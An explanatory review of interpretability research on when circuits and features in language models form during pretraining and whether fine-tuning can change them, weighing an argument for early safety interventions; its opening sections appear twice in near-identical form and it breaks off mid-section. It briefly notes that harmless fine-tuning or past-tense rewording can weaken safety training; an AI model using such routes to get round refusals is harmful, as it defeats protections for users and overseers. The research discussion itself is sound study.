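# When structures inside language models settle during pretraining, and whether later training can change them

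## How a model is trained and studied, and the argument that early structure is fixed

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Its behavior depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Most developers release only the finished weights, if they release any, but a few also publish checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. By comparing checkpoints, researchers have found that some of a model's internal machinery appears within the first few per cent of training. The argument that early structure is fixed goes beyond this finding and makes several separate claims: that this machinery then stays as it is, that fine-tuning and safety training can only work around it, and that anyone who wants a safer model must therefore act early.

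### Next-token training

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position it outputs the probability that every token in its vocabulary has of coming next. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. This quantity is also called surprisal, as Trott explains in *How a model got its weights*. In "she buttered the toast", the loss for "toast" is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 4.6 if the model gave it one in a hundred.

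After each batch of text, the training software calculates, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight alone increased slightly. Together, these rates are called the gradient. The software then moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss.

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

That is one training step, except that real optimisers rescale the gradient first. Developers choose this procedure and the data, but not the structures that form inside the model, so researchers have to look for those afterwards.

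The learning rate sets how far the weights move, and it usually changes over a run. It climbs from zero during a short warm-up and then, on one widely used schedule, decays along half a cosine wave. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) gives the formula, which amounts to this:

rate = floor + ½ × (peak − floor) × (1 + cos πp)

Here p is the fraction of the decay period that has passed. With a floor of zero, the learning rate is still 99.9% of its peak when p is 2%, but only about 2.4% of its peak when p is 90%. The same text therefore changes the weights much less near the end of a run than near the beginning. Some developers avoid this by keeping the rate constant after warm-up. *Loop the Loopies!* describes two models trained this way, partly because high-quality data that arrives late can have less influence under a decaying rate.

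## How a model is trained and studied, and the argument that early structure is fixed

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Most developers release only the finished weights or none, but a few also publish checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. By comparing checkpoints, researchers have found that some of a model's internal machinery appears within the first few per cent of training. This finding may suggest that the machinery then stays as it is, that fine-tuning and safety training can only work around it, and that anyone who wants a safer model must therefore act early. These are separate claims, and distinguishing them requires some more terms.

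### Next-token training

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, also called surprisal, as Trott explains in *How a model got its weights*. If "she buttered the" is followed by "toast", the loss is 0.69 when the model gave "toast" a probability of one half, and 4.6 when it gave one in a hundred.

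After each batch of text, the training software calculates the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. It then moves each weight in the direction that would lower the loss.

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

That is one step. Real optimisers rescale the gradient first, but the principle is the same. Developers choose this procedure and the data but not the internal structures that result, so researchers have to look for those structures afterwards.

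The learning rate sets how far the weights move, and it usually changes over a run. It climbs from zero during a short warm-up and then, on one widely used schedule, decays along half a cosine wave. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) gives the formula, which amounts to this:

rate = floor + ½ × (peak − floor) × (1 + cos πp)

Here p is the share of the decay that has passed. With a floor of zero, the rate is still 99.9% of its peak when p is 2%, and about 2.4% of its peak when p is 90%. Each step near the end of such a run therefore moves the weights very little. Some developers avoid this. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026), a report on two language models, describes holding the rate constant after warm-up, because good data that arrives late can have less influence under a decaying rate.

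### Heads, neurons, features and circuits

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. At each position in the text, the model keeps a long list of numbers, and every layer adds to that list twice. First, the layer's attention heads copy information from earlier positions to the current one. Then a feed-forward block, or MLP, transforms the information at the current position. A neuron is one hidden unit in that block. Pythia-1b, a small model often used in this literature, has 16 layers, each with 8 heads and 8,192 neurons, for a total of 128 heads and about 131,000 neurons.

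Single neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also look for features. A feature is a direction in the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes a text) that represents one recognisable property of the input. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, also require that strengthening or weakening a feature changes the associated behaviour.

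A circuit is the set of heads, neurons and connections that carries out one behaviour. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard example of a sentence in which John and Mary go to the store and John gives a drink to somebody. The model should continue with "Mary". Some heads in the circuit suppress the name that has already occurred twice, and others copy the remaining name to the output. To check a circuit, researchers run the model on this sentence but replace the activations outside the circuit with those from a version in which Mary gives the drink. If the model still predicts "Mary", the circuit is producing the answer. Tigges and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the full model's performance.

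Ablation is the cruder and more common test: switch a component off, or fix it at its average value, and see what breaks. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, apply it to phrases such as "the keys to the cabinet", after which a model should put "are" above "is". They measure the gap G, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, averaged over many sentences. Then they replace a component's output with its average, measure the new gap G′, and compute

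necessity = (G − G′) / G

If a gap of 3 falls to 0.6, the component's necessity is 0.8. Researchers measure its sufficiency by inserting its activations from "the key to the cabinet" into the run on "the keys to the cabinet" and seeing how far the prediction moves towards "is".

Neither measure is conclusive. A model can have several heads that do the same job, in which case ablating one has little effect even though it was working. Trott reports this for larger models. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in a behaviour.

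Repeating an ablation at successive checkpoints shows how a structure's effect on behaviour develops during training. Trott and a co-author did this for heads that help small models separate the senses of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". Removing the heads had no effect at the earliest checkpoints but hurt performance at later ones. Formation can therefore be defined as the point at which a structure first has a measurable causal effect on behaviour. Settling is the point after which a stated measure of the structure changes no more than measurement noise. The choice of measure matters because a structure can settle by one measure and keep changing by another.

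### The stages of training

Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers published the data, code and intermediate checkpoints. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the recipe for versions with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (roughly, weights).

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. The 7-billion-parameter version was trained on 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text. Its learning rate peaked after 2,000 steps and fell to a tenth of the peak by the end of pretraining. Next came midtraining, which generally means a last stage of base-model training on selected data, usually with a falling learning rate. Here the developers selected 100 billion tokens to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. The model was then trained on a further 50 billion tokens,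 rich in long documents, to handle longer inputs. The result is a base model, which continues text and has had no dedicated training as an assistant.

Post-training for the reasoning version of Olmo 3 had three stages. Supervised fine-tuning continued next-token training on about 2.3 million worked responses, with two passes over each. Preference training then used up to 200,000 pairs of better and worse responses, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own answers, used roughly 100,000 prompts. About 90,000 of the supervised examples, or 4%, came from safety datasets. Even if every supervised example were 32,000 tokens long, the two passes would total around 145 billion tokens, or about 2.5% of pretraining.

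The stages overlap more than their names suggest. Ettinger and colleagues put instructions and reasoning traces into midtraining to prepare the model for later training.

### The models behind the evidence

Much of the evidence comes from Pythia, a suite of models that the research group EleutherAI built to study training. It contains ten model sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Each model trained on about 300 billion tokens over 143,000 steps and has 154 public checkpoints. Eleven of those fall in the first 512 steps and the rest come every 1,000 steps, so there are only two between step 512 and step 3,000, a period when much changes.

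A single training run can also mislead, because the random starting weights and the order of the data both affect the result. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds nine training runs at each of five model sizes, using different random seeds for the weights and data order. These 45 runs produced about 7,000 new checkpoints. The largest models have only 410 million parameters because of the cost of training.

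The OLMo models are larger and closer to current practice. OpenCoder, a family of code models with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, also has public intermediate checkpoints from a run of about 2.5 trillion tokens.

All of these models are much smaller than the ones people use most. The leading commercial developers generally do not disclose the sizes of their models, but DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from the end of 2024, has 671 billion parameters, about 37 billion of them active for any one token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. It has 21 times as many total parameters as the larger Olmo 3, 56 times as many as the largest Pythia, and over 1,600 times as many as the largest model with extra seeds. Pythia also includes only base models, so researchers who want to study how fine-tuning changes them have to do the fine-tuning themselves.

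### The argument for acting early

Set out as premises, the argument is this:

1. Some structures inside a model form early in pretraining.
2. Once formed, they stop changing.
3. Later training cannot change what has stopped changing.
4. The traits that safety work cares about rest on such structures.

Therefore data filtering and other safety interventions must come before those structures settle.

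This argument is a reconstruction, and the works that support it mostly address only one premise each. A common example for the first premise is subject-verb agreement. Yao and colleagues found that Pythia models learn it within the first 2% of training. They leave the second premise open, asking whether the mechanism at that point is "effectively learned and frozen in place".

The third premise is plausible largely because of the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, while later training teaches it which style and format to use. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) collects the usual grounds for it. Training on a thousand examples can make a base model good at following instructions, and fine-tuning can work while adjusting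 less than 1% as many parameters as the model contains. Sometimes a well-designed prompt is enough, with no change to the weights. The argument is that such light interventions must be selecting among abilities that already exist and leaving the underlying mechanisms unchanged. The hypothesis is weaker than premise 3 because it describes what post-training typically does, while the premise is about what post-training could ever do.

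The fourth premise covers traits such as refusing dangerous requests or lacking dangerous knowledge. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers leave problems to "fix in post", after pretraining, and that the resulting safety training is brittle. Harmless fine-tuning can weaken it, and so can putting a request in the past tense. The paper calls for developers to monitor models during training and intervene before it ends. This argument does not need premise 2, since one can favour earlier intervention because it takes fewer resources or is more thorough, without believing that late intervention is impossible.

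Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) note in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* that safety interventions late in pretraining may be superficial and easy to remove, but that very early ones may damage the model's abilities before it has learned basic linguistic structure.

If structure formed early in pretraining is fixed, a developer who discovers a problem in a finished model may have to repeat pretraining, which is expensive. For the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, the stages from pretraining through long-context training took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors, compared with about nine days for post-training.

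### Four meanings of "fixed"

Premises 2 and 3 both depend on what it means for a structure to be fixed. It can mean that the behaviour is unchanged, that the components are unchanged, that the weights are unchanged, or that the structure resists retraining. An invented example shows how a structure can be fixed in one sense but not another.

Suppose a model learns by step 1,000 to close quotation marks, and still closes 99% of them at step 140,000. The behaviour is fixed, but the attention head it depends on can still change. Ablating head A might destroy the ability at step 1,000, while at step 100,000 ablating A has no effect and ablating head B destroys it.

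From step 100,000 to step 120,000, B is the head that matters at every checkpoint, so the components are now fixed as well. B's weights keep changing, though, because earlier layers are still changing how they encode the position of the opening mark, and each gradient step adjusts B to match.

After step 120,000, the learning rate is close to zero and B's weights hardly move. A developer then raises the learning rate again and fine-tunes the finished model on a few hundred texts with no closing quotation marks. After fifty steps, B no longer closes quotation marks. The weights had been stable because the updates were tiny, so their stability was not evidence that the ability would resist retraining.

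Some of the inferences do work in reverse. If no weight in the model changes, then the same head does the same job with the same result. Resistance to retraining is separate from the other three, because a structure could drift throughout pretraining and still be very hard to train away.

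## Which structures form early and which form late

The first premise, that some structures form early in pretraining, is the best supported of the four, but how early depends on what researchers measure. The direct way to date a structure's formation is to ablate it at successive checkpoints and find the first one where this hurts performance. That takes a lot of work, so many studies use a substitute. Some use the checkpoint where the model's score on a task passes a threshold, and others use the one where the structure itself, such as an attention head with a characteristic pattern, becomes detectable.

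A model may contain a working structure long before its score rises above chance, because the structure at first pushes the model towards the wrong answer. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes such a case in the Pythia models. Their performance falls below chance within the first 3,000 steps and then recovers, and the activations at the second mention of a sentence's subject reverse their causal role between early and late checkpoints.

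Detection has a different weakness because it can pick up information the model does not use. In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) replaced the activations of seven models with simplified versions built from a selection of components. They retained 73% of the candidate components when selecting them to reconstruct the activations, but 6.6% when selecting them to preserve the model's predictions. Accuracy fell by only 0.8 percentage points with the smaller selection, so most of what one could read from the activations made little difference to the next token.

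Even a causal test can mislead if it is flexible enough. One method in *CausalGym* (2024) searches for the direction in the activations whose replacement most changes the output, and it finds an effect in Pythia-1b before any training.

### Induction heads

Induction heads continue a sequence that has already occurred once in the text. Suppose a story introduces a character called Vela Koss, and the word "Vela" comes up again two pages later. The model has never met this name before, but it can predict "Koss" with two attention heads in different layers (treating each name as one token):

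1. At the first "Koss", a previous-token head copies information from the position just before it. The list of numbers at "Koss" now also records that "Vela" came before.
2. At the second "Vela", an induction head in a later layer searches the earlier positions for one that records "Vela" as its predecessor, and finds "Koss".
3. The induction head copies "Koss" to the current position, which raises its probability of coming next.

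The induction head uses the previous-token head's output, so it is of little use until the previous-token head works. This fits the order of development that *stagewise development in neural networks* reports in a small model. The model first learns common pairs of tokens, then longer sequences. It then starts to form previous-token heads before completing the induction circuit.

Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads in 2022 and linked their appearance to a bump in the loss curve. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, measured when they form in three larger models: Pythia-1b, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters but uses about 1 billion for any one token. Xu gave each model 2,000 sequences of random tokens in which a pair A B is followed later by another A. For every head, Xu divided the second A's attention to B by its attention to other positions, and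 counted the head as an induction head if the ratio was at least 50. Pythia-1b had three or more induction heads at about 6 billion tokens (2% of the way through training), OLMo at 23 billion (0.8%) and OLMoE at 20 billion (0.4%).

All of these are upper limits, because OLMoE's first public checkpoint is at 20 billion tokens and Xu's main comparison for Pythia-1b skips everything between 1.1 and 6.3 billion. A separate calibration test in the same paper shows that at least one head in Pythia-1b already had a ratio of 125 at step 1,000, or about 2.1 billion tokens. This agrees with Tigges and colleagues, who found that induction heads emerge soon after 2 billion tokens in most Pythia models.

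A single head can also have two formation dates, depending on what is measured. Xu computed a second quantity, the participation ratio, which measures how many directions a head's output spreads over as the input varies. In the head that became Pythia-1b's strongest induction head, the participation ratio jumped from 2.6 to 27 by about 0.5 billion tokens. The same head's attention ratio was 0.2 at that point, 3.9 at 1.1 billion tokens and 172 at 6.3 billion. Its output had become varied well before it performed recognisable induction, so the participation ratio is better evidence that some structure was forming than of which structure it was.

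Induction heads in the same model can also form at different times. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) measures the complexity that each head's weights encode in a two-layer model with two induction heads. By this measure, one developed several thousand steps after the other.

### Grammar and other simple tasks

Tigges and colleagues traced the circuits for four tasks throughout training in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Two of the tasks were the John-and-Mary sentence and subject-verb agreement. In the third, the model should continue "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" with "he". In the fourth, it should complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32.

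The heads in the circuit were scored at each checkpoint for particular functions. Successor heads, which raise the probability of the next item in a series, such as Friday after Thursday, emerged at about the same time as the induction heads, and the models began to choose valid years immediately afterwards. Name-mover heads, which copy the remaining name to the output in the John-and-Mary task, emerged between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the models began to succeed at it. The timing suggests that these heads produced the abilities, and separate causal tests confirmed that heads of these types took part in the circuits. The method is less informative about checkpoints before a model can do the task, because a circuit extracted from such a model generally means little.

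Adding parameters reduced the number of tokens a model needed to learn a task only up to a modest size. On the John-and-Mary task, the models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters learned more slowly than those with 410 million to 2.8 billion. Tigges and colleagues suggest that the rate at which the heads emerge limits how fast a model can learn.

Eight billion tokens is 2.7% of Pythia's training but only about 0.05% of DeepSeek-V3's, so "the first few per cent of training" may not describe when these structures form in a much longer run. It is uncertain whether the same token counts apply to a model of DeepSeek-V3's size. If they do, an intervention would have to begin almost from the first batch to act before these structures form.

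Some grammatical mechanisms take shape in stages. *CausalGym* traces how Pythia-1b determines whether "any" is acceptable, which depends on whether a word such as "no" came earlier. At step 1,000, the model moves this information more or less directly from the earlier word to the prediction. By step 3,000, it also passes the information through intermediate words. For another construction, in which "who" or "that" signals a gap later in the sentence, the mechanism appears at step 2,000 and gains another component after step 10,000.

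The earliest dates based on ablation are for semantic roles (who did what to whom, where and with what). In *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2025) used pairs of prompts such as "The courier delivered the package to the", where the next word should be a destination like "office", and "The courier delivered the package with the", where it should be an instrument like "truck". At each checkpoint of Pythia-1b, they estimated which connections mattered most for the right continuation. For each role, they recorded the step from which ablating the circuit consistently hurt performance and the step from which the set of the 20 most important components stabilised, with at least 15 of the 20 carrying over between checkpoints.

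| Role | Ablation hurts from step | Top components stabilise at step |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | 32 | 128 |
| Location | 128 | 128 |
| Time | 512 | 5,000 |
| Beneficiary | never consistently | 50,000 |

Step 32 is only about 67 million tokens into training, and there are reasons to be cautious about it. Aljaafari and colleagues give more than one criterion for a harmful ablation. In one place any drop counts if it persists over two checkpoints, while in another the drop must be statistically significant, which is a much harder test to meet so early in training. They also say that structure stabilises before the circuit becomes indispensable, but their table shows the reverse for instrument and time. The finding that development was gradual is more secure. When they tried to locate a turning point for the time role, the 95% confidence interval ran from step 128 to step 114,000.

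The same kind of knowledge appears to develop more smoothly when measured by how well classifiers can detect it. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) reports how accurately small classifiers could read semantic roles from successive checkpoints of four models with 0.4 to 57 million parameters. Accuracy levelled off within 10 to 20 passes through the training data and then stayed roughly flat. In Pythia-1b, by contrast, the extent to which the beneficiary circuit alone could account for the model's performance rose sharply at step 50,000, fell again and partly recovered. The models are too different for a strict comparison, but steady detection accuracy does not guarantee that a model's use of the information is stable.

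### Matching features between checkpoints

The methods above require researchers to know in advance what they are looking for. A crosscoder can list features without that knowledge and follow them through training. If researchers instead extracted features from each checkpoint separately, they could not match the resulting lists, because the same property may lie in a different direction at each checkpoint.

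A crosscoder is an auxiliary network that builds one list for all the checkpoints. It takes the activations that every checkpoint produces for the same token and computes a single strength for each feature. From these strengths it then has to reconstruct the activations of each checkpoint:

activations at checkpoint t ≈ f₁ × d₁(t) + f₂ × d₂(t) + … + b(t)

Here f₁ is the strength of feature 1 on this token, which is the same at every checkpoint, d₁(t) is the direction of feature 1 at checkpoint t, and b(t) is a constant offset. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and strong features with long directions. If a feature plays no part in the activations at some checkpoint, a long direction there would add to both penalties, so training shrinks that direction towards zero. The length of d₁(t) at successive checkpoints therefore gives a growth curve for feature 1.

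In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints each of Pythia-160m and Pythia-6.9b. They found two phases. Until about step 1,000, the models mostly learn how often each token occurs and which tokens tend to follow which, and the loss falls quickly, approaching the lowest value a model could reach from those frequencies alone. Most lasting features begin to form around step 1,000. A smaller set of features exists in the random starting weights, dips and recovers around step 128, and then fades.

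Feature directions also change most at step 1,000. A typical feature's direction before that step is nearly at right angles to its direction afterwards, and it then rotates slowly. Most emergent features were present in more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints. A feature that appeared at step 1,000 and never disappeared would be present in only 66%, because 11 of the checkpoints come before that step.

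Most induction features found with crosscoders appear later in training than induction heads. Ge and colleagues counted a feature as an induction feature if it was active on the second A in a sequence A B … A B but not on the first. In Pythia-6.9b, most of these features appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000 (roughly 21 to 210 billion tokens), at least ten times later than the heads. Features that respond to the previous token appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000.

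The two methods track different things. An induction head is a general mechanism that can work on almost any pair of tokens, while the crosscoder finds particular properties in the output of one middle layer. Plausibly, the general heads form first and the model keeps building more specific features on top of them. If so, induction doesn't form at a single time, even within one model.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used crosscoders to find which features matter for subject-verb agreement at different points in training. Pythia-1b's accuracy rose from about 50% (chance) at 128 million tokens to over 90% at 4 billion, then hardly changed up to 286 billion. For each feature, they estimated how much ablating it would affect agreement at the 1, 4 and 286 billion token checkpoints, and expressed each effect as a share of the total.

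A feature for the fragment "-ans", as in "vans", had 53% of its effect at 1 billion tokens, 33% at 4 billion and 15% at 286 billion. A feature for prepositions had 99% of its effect at 286 billion. In general, detectors for particular word fragments gave way to detectors for grammatical categories, and this continued long after accuracy had levelled off. The behavioural date for agreement is therefore early, although some of the features that support it in the finished model formed later. (Whether the heads and neurons also change is the subject of the next section.)

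Features in BLOOM, a multilingual model, consolidated in a similar way. At 6 billion tokens, many of the features that mattered for agreement worked in only one language, such as a detector for English main verbs. By 341 billion tokens, the languages written in Latin script shared many more of their most important features than at 55 billion, although accuracy was similar at both points. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer. These descriptions depend on people labelling features from example texts, which Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge is partly subjective. They also estimated the features' effects from gradients instead of running every ablation.

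### Structures and abilities that appear later

Attention sinks form later than induction heads, but still early in training. These are heads that put a large share of their attention on the first token whatever the text is about, and many heads in a finished model are of this kind. Xu found that their proportion in OLMo rose from 7% at 117 billion tokens to 70% at 264 billion, more than ten times as far into training as when its induction heads formed. In OLMoE, the proportion had passed half by 419 billion tokens. Both points fall within the first 9% of training.

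More complex features also tend to form later. Ge and colleagues asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to rate the complexity of 100 features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (a theme that unites many different contexts). The ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with the training step at which each feature was strongest. That is unlikely to be chance, but it accounts for only about a tenth of the variation, so a feature's rated complexity is a poor predictor of when it will form.

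Some abilities take most of pretraining to appear. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested OLMo-2-1B over the course of pretraining on tasks that included addition, science questions and retrieving a colour from the prompt. Its accuracy was around chance for most of training. For each example, they also identified the attention heads and MLP blocks that seemed to contribute most, and measured how much the same ones recurred across examples of a task. Recurrence was highest in the first 32 billion tokens and then declined.

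So a consistent set of components was present while the model was still guessing. We would date these circuits near the start of training if we went by when they can first be detected, but far later if we went by when the behaviour appears. Ablation could not show which date is right, because a guessing model has hardly any accuracy to lose.

An ability might appear this late without being especially hard to learn, for at least two reasons. First, a strict scoring method can miss early progress. Li and Subramani counted an answer as correct only if it was the single most probable token, whereas Tigges and colleagues measured how much a model preferred one name to another, which shows slight improvement long before the right answer becomes the most probable. Second, developers often save selected material for the end of training, as Olmo 3's developers did with mathematics and question answering,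 and an ability that depends on such material will tend to appear when the material does. If this happened in OLMo-2-1B, the ability appeared late because of the training schedule, and the developers could have changed the timing by moving the data.

### From grammar to safety-relevant traits

The fourth premise is that the traits that matter for safety work depend on structures like these, which form early and then settle. The structures dated above continue repeated text, complete series, match verbs to subjects and connect words to their roles. None of them is a mechanism for refusing requests, producing abusive language, maintaining a persona or storing hazardous knowledge. The pronoun task comes closest to a socially significant trait, but it mainly tests whether a model has learned that Paul is usually a man's name. So although these studies are good evidence for the first premise,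 they provide almost no direct evidence for the fourth.

Refusal probably depends on structures that form early, since a model has to make sense of a request before it can refuse it, but this does little to support the fourth premise. Li and Subramani compared the circuits for six tasks in five finished models. When they treated each head and each MLP block as one unit, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the circuits of other tasks. At this level, unrelated tasks such as addition and science questions depend on largely the same components. If refusal depends on them too, we can't infer from this when refusal formed, or whether later training can change it without changing everything else.

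Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific to their tasks. Ablating a task's own neurons did 29.4 points more damage than ablating other tasks' neurons. But the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit, so researchers would have few to follow from one checkpoint to the next.

To test the fourth premise, researchers would have to pick a safety-relevant trait, find components that matter more for it than for unrelated tasks, and ablate them at earlier and earlier checkpoints. This looks feasible for hazardous knowledge with existing checkpoints, at least in models large enough to have such knowledge. Refusal is harder to date this way because developers mostly train it after pretraining. Pretraining checkpoints may contain only some of what refusal depends on, such as features that respond to dangerous requests,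 and researchers would need to date those separately from refusal itself.

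## Whether a circuit stays the same once behaviour is stable

Premise 2 of the argument for acting early is that a structure stops changing once it has formed. To test this, researchers have to specify which of three things should stop changing, because they can settle at different times. Behaviour settles when the model's accuracy or loss on a task stops changing by more than measurement noise. The model's reliance on the circuit settles when ablating the circuit does the same damage at every later checkpoint. Membership settles when the circuit keeps the same heads and neurons. In the two most detailed studies, behaviour was close to its final level within the first 4% of training, but membership kept changing long afterwards.

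### Subject-verb agreement in Pythia

Yao and colleagues tracked subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1b and in ten runs of Pythia-410m with different random seeds. They gave a model credit only if it preferred "are" after "the keys to the cabinet" and also "is" after "the key to the cabinet". Up to step 512 the models always preferred the singular, so all scored below 2%. By step 2,000, or 1.4% of training, Pythia-1b scored 99.0% and the median Pythia-410m run 96.9%. By the end of training these scores had fallen to 94.8% and 91.7%.

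At each checkpoint they measured a component's necessity, (G − G′) / G, and its sufficiency:

sufficiency = (G − G″) / (G − Gₛ)

G and G′ are the model's preference for "are" after "the keys to the cabinet", before and after ablation. G″ is the preference after replacing the component's activations with those from "the key to the cabinet". Gₛ is the preference when the input is "the key to the cabinet", so it should be negative.

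In the finished Pythia-1b, G is 3.48 and Gₛ is −3.48. Yao and colleagues found a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head for which G′ is 0.76 and G″ is −2.29. Its necessity is (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48, or 78%. Its sufficiency is (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48), or 83%, so swapping the activations of these 19 components had most of the effect of swapping the subject.

The attention head in this circuit, head 7 in layer 13, hardly mattered when the model first learned agreement. The table gives the lower of each head's necessity and sufficiency.

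| Step | Layer 15, head 7 | Layer 15, head 2 | Layer 13, head 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49.4% | 30.7% | under 3.5% |
| 5,000 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| 18,000 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

The head that contributed about half of the circuit's effect at step 2,000 contributed almost nothing by the end of training, and the accuracy scores did not show this change. The top three heads also changed in all ten runs of Pythia-410m, although the single most important head changed in only six.

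At each checkpoint, Yao and colleagues ranked the neurons active at the subject by their estimated contribution, then looked for the smallest top-ranked group with at least 50% necessity and 50% sufficiency. In Pythia-1b, this group shrank from 555 neurons at step 2,000 to 83 at step 5,000 and 21 at step 18,000. It then grew to 41 at step 50,000 and fell to 31 by the end of training. Of the 21 neurons in the group at step 18,000, 20 were still in it at step 50,000 and 18 at the end. The sizes are approximate because the researchers tested only powers of two and interpolated between them. In most runs of Pythia-410m, the group also shrank and then mostly persisted.

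A circuit can change even while the set of neurons in it stays nearly constant. In Pythia-1b, the agreement neurons at first passed their information mainly through head 7 in layer 15, and later mainly through head 7 in layer 13.

Two of the ten smaller runs were outliers whose loss spiked during training. In one, the spike came near step 83,000. None of the 12 neurons in its group at step 50,000 was among the 30 in its group at the end, yet its agreement behaviour did not suffer. In the other, which spiked near step 123,000, only one of 35 neurons remained, and the model lost much of its ability and had to relearn it. These are only two runs, but in the first, the model replaced even a small and apparently durable set of neurons while its behaviour stayed the same.

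### Python constructs in OpenCoder

Agreement is only one behaviour and may be an unusual case. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, followed 169 Python constructs, such as the "for" loop and the built-in function "len", in OpenCoder-1.5B. The 35 main checkpoints run from 4 billion to 2.03 trillion training tokens. The learning rate was constant throughout, so a falling rate cannot explain any slowing of change.

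Wilam showed the model prompts in which a word has its grammatical role in code, such as "for" opening a loop, and prompts in which the same word appears in a comment, quoted text or some other role. To isolate each neuron's response to the grammatical role, Wilam subtracted its average response to the second group from its average response to the first. Wilam then divided the result by the neuron's usual variation on ordinary code, so that neurons whose responses always vary widely would not dominate. The 5% of neurons with the highest scores, 7,373 out of 147,456, are the construct's carriers. Turnover is the share of carriers at one checkpoint that are no longer carriers at a later one.

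Some turnover would appear even if the model had not changed, because the scores depend on the prompts. Wilam measures this turnover in *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) by generating the prompts twice, keeping the basic code patterns but changing the names, nesting and surrounding code. At a single checkpoint, the carrier sets from the two versions overlapped by 84%. The remaining 16% is the noise unit, and only turnover beyond it counts as change. If 46% of the carriers leave between two checkpoints, for instance, the measured change is 30 percentage points. The noise unit excludes the effect of choosing different basic code patterns, which Wilam estimated separately by resampling the patterns.

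The three kinds of settling came apart:

- **Behaviour.** Wilam could measure loss for only 16 constructs, those whose grammar largely determines a nearby token, such as the colon at the end of a loop's first line. This gave 24 loss curves. By 84 billion tokens, or 4% of training, 15 had fallen. Over the other 96% of training, 20 stayed flat, 4 rose and none fell.
- **Reliance.** For the same constructs, Wilam compared the damage from ablating the current carriers with the damage from ablating random sets of the same size. The median extra loss was 0.06 nats at 4 billion tokens, 0.25 at 84 billion and 0.40 at the end. (A nat is the unit of loss when one uses natural logarithms.) The 95% intervals overlap, so it is clearer that the model relied on its carriers than by how much this reliance grew.
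- **Membership.** The carriers of all 169 constructs were still changing at the last checkpoint. Over 20,000 to 30,000 steps, the change beyond noise fell from 40 points to 30 during the last 96% of training, but 30 points is still about twice the noise unit.

By the end of training, only 14% of the neurons that had been carriers at 84 billion tokens were still carriers. Ablating the old carriers raised the loss by 0.14 nats more than ablating a random set, but the interval ran from −0.01 to 0.42, so Wilam could not distinguish the two effects. The old carriers may still have had some effect, since ablating them raised the loss more than ablating a random set for 10 of the 14 constructs tested. But the current carriers mattered more, and a researcher who located a construct at 84 billion tokens and ablated those neurons in the finished model would mostly have missed it.

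### Whether the method could have found settling

To test whether the finding that nothing settled could be a failure of detection, Wilam added artificial settling to the real turnover curves and measured how often the dating rule found it. The rule found over 99% of abrupt settlings at every date tested from 84 billion to 1.5 trillion tokens. It also found over 99% of gradual settlings up to 500 billion tokens, but none at 1 or 1.5 trillion. It gave no false positives in 338 curves without artificial settling. The record therefore rules out abrupt settling over most of the run, but the rule could have missed carriers that began to settle gradually in the second half.

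Getting to this rule took several corrections, and two of the errors would have produced convincing but false settling dates.

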